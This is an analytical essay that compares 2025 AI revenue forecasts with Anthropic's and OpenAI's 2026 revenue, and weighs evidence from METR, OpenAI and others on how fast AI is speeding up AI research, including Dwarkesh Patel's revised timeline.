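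Erdil also found that AI companies were earning about $10,000 a year for each H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, or its equivalent. That figure had barely changed since ChatGPT appeared, although models had become far more capable. The industry's revenue had grown because it was running more chips. Patel assumes that better models will bring in more money, but in those years they brought in about the same amount per chip, and customers may have received much of the improvement at no extra charge.

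### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. It first sped up, with quarterly revenue rising 144% between the first and second quarters, then slowed to 47% in the third. If sustained, that quarterly rate would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year.

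OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and reached $10 billion in the third. Dina reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic calculates this figure by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions to a full year.

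| Annualised revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | $2 billion |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| 2025 | $9–10 billion | over $20 billion |
| First quarter of 2026, times four | $19 billion | $23 billion |
| Second quarter, times four | $46 billion | $27 billion |
| Third quarter, times four | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Latest | $81 billion | about $50 billion |

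Together the two labs were at about $131 billion. Patel's $2 trillion was about 15 times that amount, compared with 80 to 100 times their total a year earlier.

So far, the extrapolations have been too cautious. The AI Futures Project's curve gives $82 billion for the end of 2026. Its starting point was somewhat low, but even 4.1-fold growth from the roughly $30 billion these two labs were making at the end of 2025 would give $123 billion, and they passed that two months early. Greenblatt's tripling would have produced only about $60 billion after a year.

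Larsen's curve puts Anthropic at $100 billion by the end of December. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) put Anthropic above $65 billion in mid-August, so it grew by about a quarter in ten weeks, a rate that would triple it in a year. At that pace it would end the year at about $97 billion. That would almost match Larsen's curve for 2026, but the same growth rate would be much too slow to match it through 2027.

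Anthropic's growth also suggests that Erdil's finding about chips no longer held. The company's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, while Amodei said the industry's computing power was tripling each year. Unless Anthropic's own computing power grew far faster than that, it was earning more per chip or had moved chips from training models to serving customers. Only higher earnings per chip would be a sign that its models had become more valuable.

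Revenue has to double four times to grow from $131 billion to $2.1 trillion. If it triples every year, that takes two and a half years, until spring 2029. If the growth rate instead falls by 30% after each doubling, as Erdil suggests, the doublings take about 8, 11, 15 and 22 months, and revenue reaches $2.1 trillion in mid-2031. The slowdown adds only about two years because just four doublings remain.

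### Patel's forecast for 2030

Patel expected AI to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. This was a bold forecast at the end of 2025, when even $200 billion was nearly seven times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later it looks cautious, because the two labs would reach $200 billion in early 2027 if their revenue tripled each year, and in late 2027 even if growth fell to 50% a year.

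The forecast could now prove too low. The two labs' revenue would stay below $1 trillion until the end of 2030 only if its growth averaged less than about 63% a year. That would be a sharp slowdown from 2026, though such slowdowns are not unusual in other industries, and a price war could cause one even if customers were using far more AI.

Patel also expected models to still lack important abilities when they reached that revenue. Whether this is consistent with his revenue forecast depends on how much of the value of the models' work goes to the labs. Suppose revenue is $500 billion in 2030 and W is still $20 trillion. If labs receive the full wage for the work their models do, AI will be doing 2.5% of knowledge work, and Patel could easily be right about what it lacks. If they receive a tenth of the wage, as Greenblatt assumed, AI will be doing 25% of knowledge work.

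## Automated AI research and Patel's change of forecast in 2026

Even if low revenue shows that AI can't yet do most jobs, AGI could still be near. AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, but a model that could do their work might help build a successor that could do everyone else's. AI could speed up AI research before it can replace accountants and editors, and that research could then supply the abilities that models lack.

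Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in his comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, to explain why he expected models to learn on the job by the end of 2028, while Patel expected it in 2032. He thought AI would outperform the best human programmers by about early 2028, which would speed up research. AI would then take over the rest of the research, speeding it up further, and an innovation that had seemed due in 2032 would arrive "later that same year". Research would have to go roughly five times as fast to fit four years of progress into about ten months.

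### Do models need to learn on the job?

Ryan Greenblatt, who had guessed that something else was holding models back at most useful tasks, also denied that people learn in a fundamentally different way from models. He supposed that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. Labs can train models similarly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Models benefit less from it because they judge their own work poorly and learn less from each example. Greenblatt considered these differences a matter of degree and said both were shrinking.

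He also expected labs to automate AI research before models learned as efficiently as people. A human brain, on his rough estimate, does 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while labs would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model. That is

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes.

A model that learned as much from each calculation as a person does would therefore be vastly superhuman almost immediately. Patel had similarly said in June that AI able to learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent. He and Greenblatt agreed on how powerful this ability would be, but Greenblatt thought labs could automate research without it by giving models far more data and practice than any person gets.

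The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Patel could do more with the models he had. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he suggested starting each session with passages Patel had already corrected, since a few paragraphs were enough to teach a model Patel's style. He also suggested that programmers explain an optimisation in the code so that Claude Code wouldn't undo it, though he didn't know whether this worked yet.

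Dario Amodei went further in February 2026, when he told Patel that labs could earn trillions of dollars without solving continual learning. Models learn a lot in training and can also take in a million tokens during a session, which might take a person days or weeks to read. As evidence, he cited programming, where Anthropic's engineers seldom complained that Claude hadn't worked at the company for a year, because it could read the code they were working on. He also thought there was a good chance that labs would solve continual learning within a year or two.

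Patel answered that programming is a special case because the codebase, all of a program's code, serves as a memory, and few other jobs have anything like it. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because the model had read the codebase and learned what a new employee takes six months to learn. For video editing, he imagined a model that studied Patel's past edits, read viewers' comments and questioned the staff.

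Patel's objection works well for video editing, where much of what an editor knows has never been put into words. It is weaker for AI research, because researchers write code and record the results of their experiments. If programming is an exception, much of AI research is too, and AI research is the only job AI has to be able to do for Kokotajlo's argument to hold.

### Patel changes his mind

Patel had considered this argument in December 2025 and rejected it. People had told him that a million copies of an "automated Ilya" (a reference to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever) would figure out how AI could learn from experience. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's learning abilities would solve a problem that people had struggled with for most of a century. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

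Patel also thought the labs' own behaviour counted against the idea that they would soon automate AI research. They were training models to make PowerPoint slides, a skill a model doesn't need to do the work of a researcher like Ilya Sutskever. But a lab that expected to automate research soon would still want to sell models that make slides in the meantime, if only to pay for computing.

On 13 November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected superintelligence, by which he meant AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that this was at least the better part of a decade away.

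Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. He recalled that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. This also answers what he had said in December, because a system that lacked abilities people have had still solved a problem that defeated them for generations.

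He argued that AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, and many results matter mainly for the theories they lead to, whereas labs want a training method that produces a better model and can measure whether it does. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because important parts were already known. A tireless system with wide knowledge of the field might have combined them.

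The example benefits from hindsight. In 2015 a researcher would have had to pick out the transformer from many other combinations. Testing an idea on a large model takes far more computing power than checking most proofs, so persistence may achieve less in AI research than it has in mathematics.

Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on significant parts of the research and writing. Patel's new argument is also close to the one Kokotajlo made to him seventeen months earlier, so Patel's change of view is not independent support for Larsen and Kokotajlo's forecast.

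### Evidence from inside the labs

Patel also cited evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. The most important came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They were confident that the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing used for training.

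The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. At the low end, Anthropic would need eleven months for what used to take it a year, and at the high end about four. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although labs give it access to their models.

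Even so, the estimate partly answers a doubt Patel raised in February, when he told Amodei about a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei estimated that coding models then gave a speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before. METR inferred the doubling from how fast Anthropic's models improved, so its estimate doesn't depend on whether the staff felt productive.

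OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use AI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than people. But an agent can spend a whole day on a dead end, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the completed four-to-eight-hour agent tasks. Agents did very little high-level planning. Patel also cited Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

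Several other forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but thought they should have made it months before, when the labs were already describing their own pace. He put the chance that AI could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worried that some people now treated superintelligence that year as the baseline.

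### What Patel kept

On 24 November Patel answered his critics in a conversation with Max Farrens, his general manager. One reader who used AI at work every day had written that he saw nothing like the progress the essay described. Patel largely agreed. He said that models were "currently worse than humans at almost everything", and that it was totally wrong to think that GPT-6, which still couldn't be his video editor, could automate all white-collar work.

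Patel therefore gave up very little of his 2025 argument. He still thinks models lack abilities that make people valuable, and that this limits what they can do for firms. He no longer thinks those abilities must take many years to arrive. He describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence, like GPT-3, but much better at practically everything. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 took about six years, and he expects AI researchers to make that much progress in one.

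Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that someone must first define what to improve. She argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague idea into a measure that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements made for one task carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, for example, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

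He had also paid for a study of the data and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from generating artificial examples. AI researchers can do both without being experts in law or biology, so an automated researcher might be able to as well.

Patel's own example suggests that improvements spread unevenly, though. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6, models went from failing at arithmetic to solving a Millennium Prize problem, but he still employs video editors. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, expects progress to remain uneven. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks AI could automate much of the research on current kinds of model within two or three years. He expects this to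 make models cheaper and experiments easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, labs could automate much of their research and still lack a model that could replace Patel's editors.

### Research that earns nothing

Revenue is a poor gauge of this route to AGI because AI research is such a small part of knowledge work. If the leading labs employ 10,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, their pay comes to $10 billion, or 0.05% of the $20 trillion knowledge workers earn. If AI did all their work and somebody paid full wages for it, that would add only about 8% to the $131 billion in revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI were making in autumn 2026.

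In practice nobody would pay, because a lab uses its own models, so none of this use would count as revenue. OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Emberson found that total use was doubling about once a month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). If 1,000 researchers averaged $2,000 a day for 250 working days, they would use $500 million worth a year, which is 1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Seven more doublings would bring that to $64 billion, more than OpenAI earns from all its customers, though growth that fast can't last long.

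A lab might even give up revenue for research. In Amodei's simplified example, $50 billion of computing serves customers and brings in $150 billion. Moving $20 billion of that computing to research would reduce revenue to $90 billion. The better the lab's models were at research, the more reason it would have to make the move. Computing already moves easily within research at OpenAI. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model, and over the following week, in the training it analysed, other models took up about 85% of the computing Astra had lost. Taking computing from customers would be harder, since labs need revenue from them to pay for data centres.

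Revenue should still rise once a lab sells the models its automated researchers have built. But it would rise after the research had sped up, so it could not be used as an early sign of the speed-up.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

Much of the evidence for faster research comes from tasks with a clear score. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the study covered only one task, and the results could be measured by timing the script.

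In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's tests of public models and found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

Agents don't always succeed even where measurement is easy. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and managed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Lambert counts inference among the easiest parts of AI work to measure, because engineers can look at speed and cost. He expects agents to master it within a few years.

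Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about how far automated research could go on a fixed supply of chips. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave around a 20% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave over 50%. Erdil himself said 10% to 20%. Both thought a serious plan was needed even at the lower figure.

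Erdil doubts a scenario in which better AI makes better use of the same computing and data, which produces still better AI, until ten years of progress take perhaps six months, a twentyfold speed-up. If researchers now spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, unlimited AI labour could only double their pace. To reach twentyfold, AI would also have to learn much more from each experiment or use far smaller ones. Kokotajlo expects this kind of progress, and thinks that models' inefficient use of data will "melt away" as research accelerates. OpenAI's records don't settle the matter, because its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before but also had much more computing than in 2025.

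Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam by the end of 2027. Patel proposed learning new games quickly as one measure of general progress. Erdil thinks models could do very well at something close to that more than a decade before they can do everyone's job.
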